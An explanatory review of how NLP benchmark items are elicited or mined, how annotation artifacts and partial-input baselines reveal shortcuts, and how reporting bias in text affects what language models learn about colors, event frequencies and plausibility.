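# Reporting bias and elicitation bias in benchmark datasets, and whether mining text from news reduces them

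## How test items are made and where human choices enter

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to predict which words are likely to follow others. Current models use that ability to answer questions and carry out instructions. Researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the replies. NIST, the US standards institute, calls benchmarks "a common measurement instrument" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice seeking comments on draft guidance for evaluators. Each benchmark item consists of a question or task and a reference answer, which is the answer that counts as correct. If an item asks whether a brick or a feather is heavier and the reference answer is "a brick", a model that replies "a feather" is marked wrong.

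A benchmark score is useful only as evidence of a broader ability. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, distinguish the task, a language skill exercised in a particular format, from the benchmark, which tries to measure that skill with a specific set of items. They concede that there is no general way to prove that a benchmark measures its task faithfully. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and describe this as a sampling problem, because a benchmark contains only a few of the items that could have been used, and how they are picked affects what the score means. One of their examples is AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a benchmark built from its questions gives little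 evidence of skill at arithmetic with larger numbers.

The three main ways to make test items are to have people write them on request, to extract them from existing text with a program, and to generate them with a language model. Bean and colleagues found new handcrafted items in 43.3% of the benchmarks, items from a language model in 31.2%, and items from human exams or other existing sources in 38.2%. They also found that 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks, so the origin of those items has to be traced through the earlier benchmarks. The shares overlap because about two thirds of the benchmarks mix sources.

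### Items that people write on request

An elicited item is one that someone wrote at a dataset builder's request. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) consists of such items. A corpus is a large collection of text that researchers use for counting, training or extraction. SNLI tests natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

When Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) wrote *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, the main hand-labelled sets held fewer than a thousand items each, too few to train a neural network on. Suitable sentence pairs are also hard to find in existing text, since newspapers do not print a statement next to another that contradicts it. The researchers therefore asked crowdworkers, people who write or check items on an online platform for a small payment per task, to write sentences.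 About 2,500 crowdworkers contributed.

Each worker saw a photograph's caption but not the photograph, and wrote three alternative captions "using only the caption and what you know about the world". The instructions included one worked example, for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field."

| What the worker had to write | Example in the instructions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A caption that is definitely true of the photo | There are animals outdoors. | Entailment |
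| A caption that might be true of the photo | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Neutral |
| A caption that is definitely false of the photo | The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradiction |

The caption is the premise, and the worker's sentence is the hypothesis. A model receives both and must choose one of the three labels. The pair's label is the reference answer. Bowman and colleagues collected 570,152 pairs this way. The labels are almost evenly represented because every worker had to write one sentence of each kind.

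The request fixes the reference answer before the worker writes the sentence, so the worker looks for words to fit that answer. Someone who has to invent one false caption after another for little pay has good reason to look for a shortcut. After a few workers used the same sentence for many different captions, the builders warned against it on their help page.

Bowman and colleagues checked the result. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers chose a label without knowing which one the writer had intended, and a label with at least three of the five votes became the reference answer. Only 2% of these pairs had no majority label, and in 6.8% the majority label differed from the writer's. This kind of check catches wrong labels but not repetition across the dataset, because a checker looks at one pair at a time. A sentence about a sleeping man can be a good contradiction in its own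 pair even though many other pairs use a similar one.

People wrote SNLI's premises on request, as well as its hypotheses. The premises come from Flickr30k, a set of roughly 160,000 captions that an earlier project crowdsourced for about 30,000 photographs. In *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017) therefore distinguish "caption bias", which SNLI inherited with its premises, from the elicitation bias that its own writing procedure added. They admit that the two may be less distinct and independent than the names suggest.

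### Items that a program cuts from existing text

A mined item comes from text that someone wrote for another purpose. It is often a cloze query, a sentence with a missing word or name that the reader must fill in. Gap-filling exercises in language exams use the same format, as the survey *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) points out.

CNN and the Daily Mail print a few short highlight sentences at the top of an article, and *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015) introduced a dataset built from them. A program deletes a name from a highlight to make a query and keeps the body of the article as the passage to read. *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network* (2016) gives the example "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says." The deleted name is the reference answer, so nobody has to write a question or label anything.

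No one wrote the news sentences to fill in a form, but people still made choices at every stage. A journalist decided that the story was worth telling, and an editor decided which points to highlight. The dataset builder then picked the outlets, the kind of sentence and the kind of word to delete.

Bowman and Dahl have a different worry, that cloze items from natural text mix reading skill with factual knowledge, and that the knowledge can outweigh the skill. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* contains a good example, the Daily Mail headline "The hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast X", which readers can complete with "cancer" without seeing the article. The dataset's builders replaced names with anonymous markers and constantly reshuffled them so that models would have to use the passage.

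### Items that a model writes

A language model can write hypotheses in place of a crowdworker. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave SNLI's instructions to several models, including GPT-4, and had them write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. For the caption "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", the crowdworker wrote the contradiction "There are two women in the living room", and GPT-4 wrote "Two women are swimming in a pool."

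Even when a language model writes the test items, a person writes the prompt, and its wording can influence the model just as instructions can influence human writers. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) suspect that the dog example primed SNLI's crowdworkers, who often used "animal" and "outdoors" in their entailed sentences. Proebsting and Poliak noticed the same pattern in their models. The words "sitting" and "couch", both from the example of a false caption, were typical of the contradictions written by the small model Mistral 7B. In each case, a single example sentence may have influenced thousands of items.

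### What a score means without the question

To interpret a score, readers need to know the chance baseline, which is the score that guessing would get. This baseline depends on the test's format. With three equally common labels it is one third, and a program that always gives SNLI's most frequent label scores 34.3%, according to Gururangan and colleagues. In ReCoRD, a set of cloze queries mined from CNN and Daily Mail articles, a program that picks a name from the passage at random finds the reference answer 18.55% of the time (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018, *ReCoRD*).

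The chance baseline assumes that the guesser knows nothing. A partial-input baseline is a model that receives only part of each item, such as the hypothesis without the premise or the options without the question. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the procedure in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. The tester decides which part to keep, removes the rest from both the training and test items, trains a model from scratch on what remains, and scores it on the reduced test items.

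In natural language inference, the hypothesis alone should not help predict the label, because the label depends on the premise. The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows from a caption about dogs in a field, is neutral given a caption about a man waving from a tractor, and contradicts a caption about two cats asleep in a kitchen, if both sentences describe the same photo. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) calls prediction without the premise "ill-defined". If a model given only the hypotheses still beats chance on new items, it must be using some regularity in how people worded them.

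Suppose a test has 300 items, 100 for each label, and a negative word such as "nobody" or "not" appears in 60 of the contradictions but in only 10 of the neutral sentences and 10 of the entailed ones. A program that never receives a premise answers "contradiction" when it finds a negative word and "entailment" when it does not. It gets 60 contradictions and 90 entailments right, which is 150 out of 300, or 50%, against a chance baseline of 33.3%. If a full model then scores 80% on the same test, 17 points of its 47-point lead over chance might not reflect skill at inference, because the program gains that many without comparing two sentences.

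Real tests have this flaw. A simple classifier that saw only the hypotheses reached 67% on SNLI, and *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) found that such models did significantly better than always guessing the most frequent label on six of the ten datasets it examined. The method also applies to mined items, since a reader who completes the headline about the bra without opening the article is acting as a partial-input baseline.

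A successful partial-input baseline proves that a cue is present, but it does not prove that a model given the whole item relies on that cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) still draws this distinction. A failed baseline does not prove that the dataset is free of cues. Feng and colleagues showed this by making a version of SNLI in which they copied every item three times, once for each label, and replaced the premise with the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance on that dataset, because identical hypotheses carry all three labels, but a model that receives the full input can read the answer from the premise.

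The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the real SNLI. When Feng and colleagues added the last noun of the premise to a hypothesis-only model's input, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. By their count, the model could now solve 15% of the items it had previously got wrong, although a noun such as "camera" gives a human reader no reason to call "The young boy is crying" a contradiction. A dataset can therefore pass the hypothesis-only check and still contain cues that let a model guess the label without the full premise.

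### Two biases and a claim about news

Reporting bias is the gap between how often something happens or is true in the world and how often text mentions it. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) gave the term this meaning and ran a program over a large body of text to collect general facts. The program extracted almost a million instances of the fact that a person may have eyes, but fewer than 1,600 of the fact that a person may have a spleen.

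Elicitation bias is distortion that arises when people produce material on request. It narrows the range of content and creates annotation artifacts, which are patterns in how items were written that let a model find the answer without doing the task.

*Ordinal Common-sense Inference* (Zhang, Duh and colleagues, 2016) describes both reporting bias and elicitation bias. Text rarely mentions that a person who walks into a room is blinking and breathing, so a system that learns only from text gets a poor estimate of how likely this is. Asking people to write down such facts does not solve the problem, because they readily agree with many inferences that they would never think to write, such as, when describing a dog, that it is larger than a pencil.

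A single sentence can show both reporting bias and elicitation bias. In *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) studied image captions and tags, and observed that people call a yellow scooter yellow but don't mention the color of yellow bananas, because bananas are usually yellow. Captions written for a dataset are elicited text, and they leave out the obvious just as newspapers do.

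This overlap makes it harder to assess the 2018 ReCoRD paper's claim that mining all its passages and queries automatically from news articles "maximally reduces the human elicitation bias". In support, the paper cites Gordon and Van Durme, Misra and colleagues, and *Ordinal Common-sense Inference*. Only the last is about elicitation in the sense used here; the other two are about reporting bias. Unfamiliarity with the literature can hardly explain the mixture, since Benjamin Van Durme co-wrote ReCoRD and two of the three works it cites.

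The claim that mining news text reduces both biases has two parts: that mining removes the narrow content and telltale wording introduced by asking people to write items, and that it recovers what text omits. There is reason to doubt the second part, because a program can extract from an article only what a journalist put there. However, answering a mined query may require knowledge that the article never states. One ReCoRD passage is about a lawsuit over Led Zeppelin's "Stairway to Heaven", and to answer the query, the reader must name the song with portions that parts of "Stairway to Heaven" resemble almost exactly. To answer "Taurus", a reader must already know that songs at the centre of a copying dispute tend to sound alike, which the passage does not say.

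## Reporting bias: what text leaves out and why

To answer the "Taurus" query, the reader has to supply something that the journalist left out. Writers leave out a great deal of this kind, and one line describes the effect on word counts:

mentions of an event = occurrences of the event × mentions per occurrence

If an event happens 1,000 times and people write about one case in a hundred, text contains 10 mentions of it. An event that happens 10 times and is mentioned every time also has 10 mentions, so a program that counts mentions would treat the two as equally common. The number of mentions is the number of occurrences multiplied by the share that people write about, and reporting bias is the difference in that share between events. Counts reflect the true proportions only if the share is the same for all the events being compared. If it differs, the ranking may still be correct, because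 one event is so much more common than another that the difference in coverage doesn't matter, but this can't be determined from the counts alone. The same formula works for properties, with the number of things that have the property in place of occurrences.

Rohde, Futrell and Lucas (2021), in *What's new?*, express the idea in probabilities. They calculate the probability of a sentence by multiplying the chance that a situation arises by the chance that a speaker who observes it will say the sentence, then adding up the results over all situations. In their example, someone looks into a room and says what is in it. "The room is full of people" is a reasonable thing to say. Nobody says that the room is full of air, although it always is. Anyone would report a room full of zombies, but that situation never arises.

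The number of times text mentions an event depends on both how often it happens and how often people report it, so mentions alone cannot establish its frequency. *Graph-Based Prediction Models for Data Debiasing* (2025) describes the same problem in health and public safety, where "reporting bias" refers to official counts that are too low or too high, such as counts of a drug's side effects. A hundred reports could come from 200 cases, half of them unreported, or from 1,000 cases, 90% of them unreported, and only outside information can show which.

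### What the counts show

Gordon and Van Durme took their counts from two sources. One was a Google collection of short word sequences from about a trillion words of web text, gathered around 2006. The other was the output of KNEXT, the program behind the earlier figures for eyes and spleens, which parses sentences and turns them into general claims. KNEXT had extracted 73 million distinct claims from news, books, blogs, Wikipedia and other text.

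Body parts are the cleanest test because nearly everyone has all of them. The web text shows a gap similar to KNEXT's. Phrases such as "my eyes" or "her eye" occur 18,455,030 times in the web text, and the matching phrases for the spleen occur 47,216 times, a ratio of about 390 to 1. "Inhaled" is almost six times as frequent as "exhaled", though people inhale and exhale equally often. Perhaps writers find smoke and fumes more worth mentioning when people breathe them in.

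Among events, "murdered" appears 2,843,529 times in the web text, "breathed" 725,034 times and "hugged" 610,040 times. In KNEXT's claims, however, breathing appears more often than murder, by 41,215 to 16,890. Gordon and Van Durme partly attribute such differences to KNEXT's filters, which discard any claim about murder that names no victim. The murder example therefore depends on the counting method, unlike the examples of the eyes and the spleen. Even in KNEXT's claims, though, breathing appears only about two and a half times as often as murder.

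People also write about success disproportionately often. "Won the race" occurs 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, yet most races have at least as many losers as winners. Phrases for taking part, such as "ran the race" and "entered the race", occur only 22,512 times in total. People write "won the academy award" more than three times as often as "nominated for the academy award", even though every winner was first a nominee.

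For crashes, Gordon and Van Durme could compare the text with US transport statistics for 2006. Dividing the number of mentions by the number of actual crashes gives an estimate of the second factor.

| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

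Someone who judged by the text alone would correctly rank car crashes as the most common but wrongly rank plane crashes above motorcycle crashes. There were more than 1,200 motorcycle crashes for each plane crash. They would also estimate that car crashes are about three times as common as plane crashes, when the true ratio was over 52,000 to 1.

The crash counts cover only the US in 2006, while the web text covers all years and places, and people still write about plane crashes from decades ago. The 7,300 mentions are therefore not mentions of the 83 crashes in the table, and the last column allows only rough comparisons between rows. Even so, the gap between planes and cars is too large for this mismatch to explain. To account for it, the ratio of plane crashes to car crashes among the events behind the web text would have to be about 18,000 times higher than it was in the US in 2006.

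Gordon and Van Durme set out to show that reporting bias exists. They did not try to estimate how widespread it is, because that would require real-world frequencies for all kinds of events and properties, most of which are unknown.

In a laboratory, unlike in web counts, the experimenter knows exactly what the speaker is looking at. Westerbeek, Koolen and Maes (2015), in *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions*, had 31 Dutch speakers describe objects on a screen so that a partner could pick each one out of a group of six. No two objects in a group were of the same type, so "the tomato" was always enough. Speakers still named the color of 75.3% of the oddly colored objects, compared with 14.3% of the normal ones. If these rates held for a crate of 90 red tomatoes and 10 blue ones, and someone described every tomato once, the descriptions would contain "red" about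 13 times and "blue" seven or eight times. A person who knew the crate only from the colors named would think that more than a third of the tomatoes were blue.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers used colors ranging from very typical to very odd. The more typical the color, the fewer speakers named it, with a correlation of −0.86.

Evidence from everyday speech supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Bergey, Morris and Yurovsky (2020), in *Children hear more about what is atypical than what is typical*, took 1,901 adjective-noun pairs from recordings of Chicago-area parents talking to their children at home. They asked online raters questions such as how common it is for a cow to be a brown cow, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average rating was about three quarters of a point below the midpoint, which was labeled "about half the time". *Language selectively encodes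 atypical features of the world*, a larger study with nearly 5,000 pairs, found that adults talking to each other and children themselves also used adjectives mostly for atypical features. But cows come in several colors, so a parent who named the color of every cow, without any bias, would also produce many pairs that are true less than half the time. The ratings don't measure how often a parent who sees a brown cow calls it brown.

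### Why people leave out the obvious

The usual explanation goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, whose *Logic and Conversation* (1975) treats conversation as cooperative and lists rules that people expect each other to follow. Two of them concern quantity: give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires, and no more. A person mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

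Grice had doubts about the rule against giving too much information, since the excess might only waste time. One answer he considered is that it can mislead, because hearers assume it has a point. In an example from earlier in his essay, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank and hears that he likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". This is true of nearly everyone who works in a bank, so mentioning it makes the friend sound dishonest. A writer who reports that a man on the street was breathing risks misleading readers in the same way.

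Readers seem to expect text to tell them something newsworthy. Decades of research had found that people read sentences about typical situations more easily. But Rohde and colleagues found settings, including text messages, in which people had less trouble with odd content, such as someone chopping carrots with a shovel.

Gordon and Van Durme add a separate force, which is that some subjects interest people however common they are. In an election with two candidates, "Smith won" and "Jones lost" convey the same fact, so Grice's rule gives no reason to prefer either. If reporters still write about the win, they do so because readers care more about winners. From informativeness and interest together, Gordon and Van Durme derive five hypotheses:

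1. The more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the point of a sentence. Nobody mentions a man with two legs or a yellow pencil, and nobody who has just said that they paid for a book adds that they then owned it.
2. The more people value something, the more likely they are to report it, even if it is no surprise. A story about a forest fire in California covers the dead and the lost homes, and hardly ever the chipmunks.
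3. Unusual facts still go unmentioned if they are trivial.
4. The bias varies with genre. Sports pages cover matches out of all proportion to crimes, and one newspaper differs from another, which matters for any test that someone builds from news.
5. Some of the knowledge that people need in order to understand text never appears in it, because they are born with it, pick it up before they can speak, or absorb it along with the language. Examples are that an object can't be in two places at once, that people can't walk through walls, and that what is above something isn't below it.

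Hair color shows that expectation alone does not explain what writers leave out. Brown hair is extremely common, so by the first hypothesis writers should leave it out, yet "brown hair" occurs 594,997 times in the web text because people care what other people look like. "Red hair" occurs 382,989 times, far out of proportion to its share of the population. By contrast, a scratch on the left arm is less common than brown hair, but hardly anyone would write about it.

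Expectation and value can have opposite effects on what gets reported, and Gordon and Van Durme do not say how much weight each has, so one can use their hypotheses to explain almost any count after the fact. The color experiments support the first hypothesis. The fifth has the most serious consequence, because if something is almost never mentioned when it occurs, collecting more text of the same kind doesn't help.

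A better test is to predict the omissions in advance. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) uses Grice's rules to predict that people will leave spatial position, exact numbers, negation and time out of image captions. Someone who photographs a cat and a dog has little reason to write that the cat is left of the dog, that there are no parrots, or what will happen next. The researchers then searched LAION-2B, a collection of captions from the web, for words such as "left of" and checked samples by hand. They estimate that 0.1% of the captions describe a spatial relation visible in the picture, 0.1% contain a real negation, 0.2% say something about before or after, and 1.7% count anything. For comparison, the word "black" occurs in 3.2%.

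People can include negations and references to time in captions, but they rarely do so unless asked. Kamath and colleagues paid people to caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the standard instructions of COCO, a widely used set of captioned photographs, 2 of the 100 captions contained a negation and 2 referred to time. With instructions that asked for both, the figures were 52 and 44. COCO's instructions forbid describing the past or future, so lifting that ban explains part of the increase in references to time, but not the increase in negations. Asking for them explicitly is an awkward remedy, because explicit requests also cause elicitation bias. Using a language model doesn't help either, since captions that GPT-4 helped write for another dataset also contained few negations and references to time.

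### False claims, skewed samples and stereotypes

Text can also mislead because it is wrong. KNEXT's output includes 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 of the reverse. The false claim may come from fantasy, a writer's mistake, or a sentence that the program misread. Fact-checking does not correct reporting bias, because the proportions would still be wrong even if every mention of a plane crash in the web text were accurate.

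An unrepresentative sample is also a different fault from reporting bias, though harder to distinguish from it. Cyc, a hand-built database of common knowledge, once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people in it from that period were. Gordon and Van Durme use the story to illustrate reporting bias, but strictly the error lay in the choice of people, since complete biographies of them all would have led to the same conclusion. The two faults often have a common cause, because people of the past who were not famous left fewer texts about themselves.

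Stereotypes are beliefs about groups, and reporting bias can make text suggest the opposite of what its writers believe. If writers mention a nurse's sex only when the nurse is a man, "male nurse" will appear more often than "female nurse", even though the writers expect nurses to be women. Reporting bias also occurs without stereotypes, as when writers rarely mention that people have spleens.

### Recovering what text omits

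Even when people don't state the obvious, they rely on it when they talk about other things, so some of it can be inferred from what they say. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that the speaker has two legs. In "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", the word "but" makes sense only if dropped glasses often break. Gordon and Van Durme recommend looking for sentences like these instead of counting direct statements. They don't expect a complete solution, and some sentences give only weak evidence. "Molly handed me a blue pencil" suggests that pencils are not always blue, but doesn't indicate what color they usually are.

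In *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies*, Jonathan Gordon and Lenhart Schubert had already tried to learn from text how often people do everyday things. "Bob hasn't slept in two days" implies that two days is a long time to go without sleep, since nobody would say it of two hours. Their program searched large collections of text for statements like this, for phrases like "every week", and for reports of the last or next time, such as "He walked the dog yesterday". It then assigned each activity a frequency from hourly to yearly. When some people claimed not to have slept for days and others for years, it favoured the shorter interval.

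Two judges rated 200 of the results from 1 (a reasonable claim) to 5 (not reasonable). Both averages were close to 2.5, halfway between leaning towards agreement and being unsure. Calling every activity daily scored worse, at 3.06 and 3.51, so the method extracts some information, but not reliably. About 30 of 100 activities that it had classed as not regular looked regular to the judges.

*Verb Physics* (Forbes and Choi, 2017) uses verbs to infer physical facts that text leaves out. People rarely write that a house is bigger than its owner, but "Tyler entered his house" implies it. The system covers 100 verbs and compares objects by size, weight, strength, rigidness and speed. It links what a verb implies to how the objects used with it compare. For example, if it is given that a person is bigger than a basketball, and finds many sentences in which people throw basketballs, it infers that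 throwers tend to be bigger than what they throw. It can then infer that a person is probably bigger than other things that people throw.

The system needs some answers from crowdworkers to start from. Given 5% of the answers about verbs and 20% of those about objects, it got 75% of new verb implications right. A simpler classifier, given only the same 5% and numerical representations of the words, got 66%. Given 20% of the verb answers and 5% of the object answers, the system got 70% of new object pairs right, and the simpler classifier again got 66%. The system had no advantage when it was given only 5% of each. Part of the improvement therefore came from people's direct answers rather than the text. Metaphorical uses of verbs, such as "contain a revolution", also cause problems.

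Pictures are another source of outside information. The system of Misra and colleagues learns from photographs and their captions or tags, and has separate components to estimate whether something is in the picture and whether a person would mention it. The estimates combine as follows:

P(mentioned) = P(present) × P(mentioned if present) + P(absent) × P(mentioned if absent)

For a photograph of bananas, the system might estimate a 0.98 chance that something yellow is present and a 0.05 chance that a person would mention it. The product is about 0.05, which fits a caption without the word "yellow". An ordinary classifier trained on the same caption would learn to label the bananas as not yellow. Text alone isn't enough to separate the two probabilities, but the system also has the picture, which shows the color, and captions that do mention yellow for other objects, such as a scooter.

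COCO also lists which objects are in each photograph, so Misra and colleagues could measure what captions left out. Of the 73 kinds of object they compared, captions mentioned even the one they most often left out about half as often as it appeared, a much smaller distortion than those in the web counts. On the same objects, their system's average precision, which measures how well it ranks pictures that contain an object above those that don't, was 66.8, against 63.7 for the method it extended. A version trained on the complete lists reached 76.3, so the system closed about a quarter of the gap between the earlier method and that version. The system's estimate of what people would mention found objects almost as well, at 66.5, which suggests that separating what is in a picture from what people would mention accounts for little of the gain on these objects. On photographs from Flickr, the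 system roughly doubled the earlier method's score, but the researchers could check it only against the tags users had chosen to write.

Whether reporting bias needs correcting depends on the task. Gordon and Van Durme concede that parsing, which means working out the grammar of sentences, requires knowing how often "cat" is the subject of "meow" in text, not how often cats meow. Text frequencies can also help a program select which conclusions are worth drawing. If John is a person, for example, it is more useful to infer that he probably has a job than that he has skin cells, even though he certainly has skin cells. Much the same is true of training a language model as of parsing, because the model's task is to predict what people write.

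## How far language models inherit reporting bias

A language model learns to predict what people write, so it should also inherit their tendency to leave things out. During training, the model gives a probability to every possible next word, and each adjustment makes the actual next word a little more likely. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found that "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. A model trained on those books predicts them best if it treats "green banana" as the more likely phrase.

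Such a model may still get the color of bananas right. The probability of a phrase depends on both how common something is and how often people mention it, and a model might learn the two separately. Asking "What color are most bananas?" removes much of the effect of how often people mention a color, because anyone who answers has to name the typical one. The choice between testing phrase probabilities and testing answers to questions therefore matters a great deal.

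Training might even push a model to work out what text leaves unsaid. After "I have two cats", a person might add "One is orange", but hardly "I have a cat", which gives the listener no new information. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, use this example to explain why predicting the next sentence may require a model to represent what follows from the previous one. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) had already proved this for an idealised case, in which speakers never repeat themselves and the model predicts them perfectly. The model's probabilities alone then reveal whether sentence x entails sentence y. In simplified form, the test is:

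score = log P(y after x) − log P(y after y)

A score of about 0 means that y is as redundant after x as it would be after itself, so x entails y.

When Merrill and colleagues tried the test on models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2, it detected entailment better than chance, but mostly in the opposite direction, with entailed sentences more likely than the theory predicts. They then searched books, news, reviews and other text, and found that people do repeat themselves. Between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences were entailed by the five before them, whereas speakers who avoid redundancy would produce fewer than one such sentence in 10,000. The models had evidently learned something about meaning, though not in the way the theory described. The absence of a sentence is also ambiguous evidence, because it can mean that the sentence is false or that it is too obvious to write. For example, hardly anyone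 follows "I have two cats" with either "I have a cat" or "I don't have a cat".

### Early models

In *Can a Gorilla Ride a Camel?*, Porada, Suleman and Cheung (2019) tried to use text to teach a model what is physically possible. A gorilla could ride a camel, though few texts would mention it, but a lake could not. Text also mentions things that don't happen. An earlier web search found "carrot" followed by "laugh" 855 times and never found "manservant" followed by "laugh", although some of the carrot results were false hits.

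The researchers extracted six million distinct subject-verb-object combinations from Wikipedia and trained BERT, a 2018 Google model, to distinguish them from random combinations. On events that people had labelled as possible or impossible, BERT got 63% right, against 50% for guessing. When trained on human labels, it got 89% right, but in that case it had the advantage of having seen every word in the test items during training.

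Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated Gordon and Van Durme's comparisons using language models instead of word counts. They used published US statistics to estimate how often things happen to a person over a lifetime, from everyday actions such as blinking to rare events such as being murdered. They then gave BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 openings such as "The person is" and recorded the score each model gave to every verb that could come next.

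Shwartz and Choi compared these scores with the life statistics using KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence was 2.94 for raw counts from web text, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. The models were closer to reality than the counts were for some frequent actions, such as blinking and eating, but further from it for breathing and thinking. They also overestimated dying even more than the web text did. BERT's top completion of "The person is" was "killed". Shwartz and Choi suggest that BERT overestimates dying because it trained on Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people.

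These figures are weak evidence about what the models had learned about the world. Even a model with perfect information about breathing would be unlikely to continue "The person is" with "breathing", because people rarely write that. Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that the scores are not frequencies. They point out that researchers often use the scores to judge how plausible something is, but their result is a good reason not to.

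Shwartz and Choi's second test, which is closer to asking a question, uses COPA, an existing benchmark that describes an event and offers two possible causes or effects. For example, when a girl finds a bug in her cereal, the options are that she lost her appetite or that she poured milk into the bowl. Shwartz and Choi inserted each option into sentences such as "As a result, she lost her appetite" and chose the option whose sentence the model assigned the highest probability. The best model, the largest GPT-2, got 61% right, while always choosing the answer position that was correct more often got 55%.

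They also tried Gordon and Van Durme's idea of learning from disappointed expectations, by adding sentences such as "Yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite". This usually lowered the score, because the models handled negation badly. When the models generated their own endings, the results ranged from dull to lurid. After a man turned on a faucet, one version of GPT generated an ending in which the water ran in a steady stream, while the largest GPT-2 generated "the man's blood was sprayed everywhere".

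### Color and the effect of scale

Color is a convenient test because people can say what color things usually are. For their color benchmark, CoDa, Paik and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate from 1 to 5 how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colors. They rejected any batch of ratings in which spinach was not mostly green. They then sorted the objects into 198 with a single typical color (like carrots), 208 with a few (like apples), and 115 that can be almost any color (like shirts).

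The benchmark can also be used to check whether writers leave out predictable colors, as the speakers in the laboratory did. In the Google books, a color word comes before 5.6% of mentions of single-color objects, compared with 20.3% of mentions of objects that can be any color.

CoDa's ratings are judgments, not measured frequencies. They put carrots at only about 80% orange, which presumably reflects how people use a five-point scale more than the actual colors of carrots. The most typical color is a safer reference answer than the exact proportions, and the scores below use it.

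| Source of the answer | Correct color for single-color objects |
|---|---|
| Counts from Wikipedia | 25.3% |
| Counts from Google's books | 43.9% |
| RoBERTa | 42.9% |
| PaLM, no worked examples | 53.0% |
| GPT-3, no worked examples | 71.2% |
| PaLM, five worked examples | 80.8% |
| GPT-3, five worked examples | 82.3% |

RoBERTa, the best text-only model that Paik and colleagues tested on these objects, did no better than counting words in books. Models also trained on images were less affected by reporting bias but not free of it. Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to shape, material and size in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, and concluded that larger models did no better.

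But all those models were small. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022), the source of the table's scores for GPT-3 and PaLM, covers models with up to 540 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with RoBERTa's 335 million. The prompt was "It is known that most bananas have the color", with other objects in place of bananas. When PaLM was given five worked examples, the correlation between its answers and human judgments rose from 0.53 at 8 billion parameters to 0.66 at 540 billion, while the correlation with word counts fell slightly, from 0.62 to 0.60. The researchers examined ten of the largest PaLM's errors and found only one clear mistake, a red picnic basket.

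Scale plainly helped, but it is less clear how. Liu and colleagues note that their word counts cover only phrases of two or three words, such as "yellow banana". Longer passages may state outright that bananas are yellow, and large models may be better at retaining them. The word "most" in the prompt may also help, since people seldom write that most bananas are green. In both cases the model would be relying on text that does state typical colors, if rarely, so its success would not extend to facts that nobody writes down.

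Color is also an easy property to learn. Black shoes and a black horse are much the same color, so a model that learns from pictures can learn "black" from one object and apply it to another. By contrast, Kamath and colleagues point out that "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike. In their tests, larger models and more data did not by themselves give image-and-text models the skills that captions leave out.

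### Impossible and merely unlikely events

Reporting bias should make unusual events harder to judge than impossible ones, because people write about unusual events when they happen. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tests this with pairs of sentences that differ only in who does what to whom. A model is right if it gives the plausible sentence a higher probability. Five models were right 93% to 98% of the time when the other sentence was impossible, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". When the other sentence was only unusual, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", they were right 74% to 84% of the time, whereas averaged human ratings picked the plausible sentence in 95% of pairs. Larger models did better on this second kind of pair, but still worse than people.

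Part of the gap may come from the test items, since people also rated the sentences in the nanny pairs as closer in plausibility. The high score on impossible events also depends on the choice of words. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", which is odd but possible, with the same sentence ending in "brake", which is impossible but uses a word related to cars. On pairs like these, all 35 models tested performed at or below chance, and smaller models often did better than larger ones.

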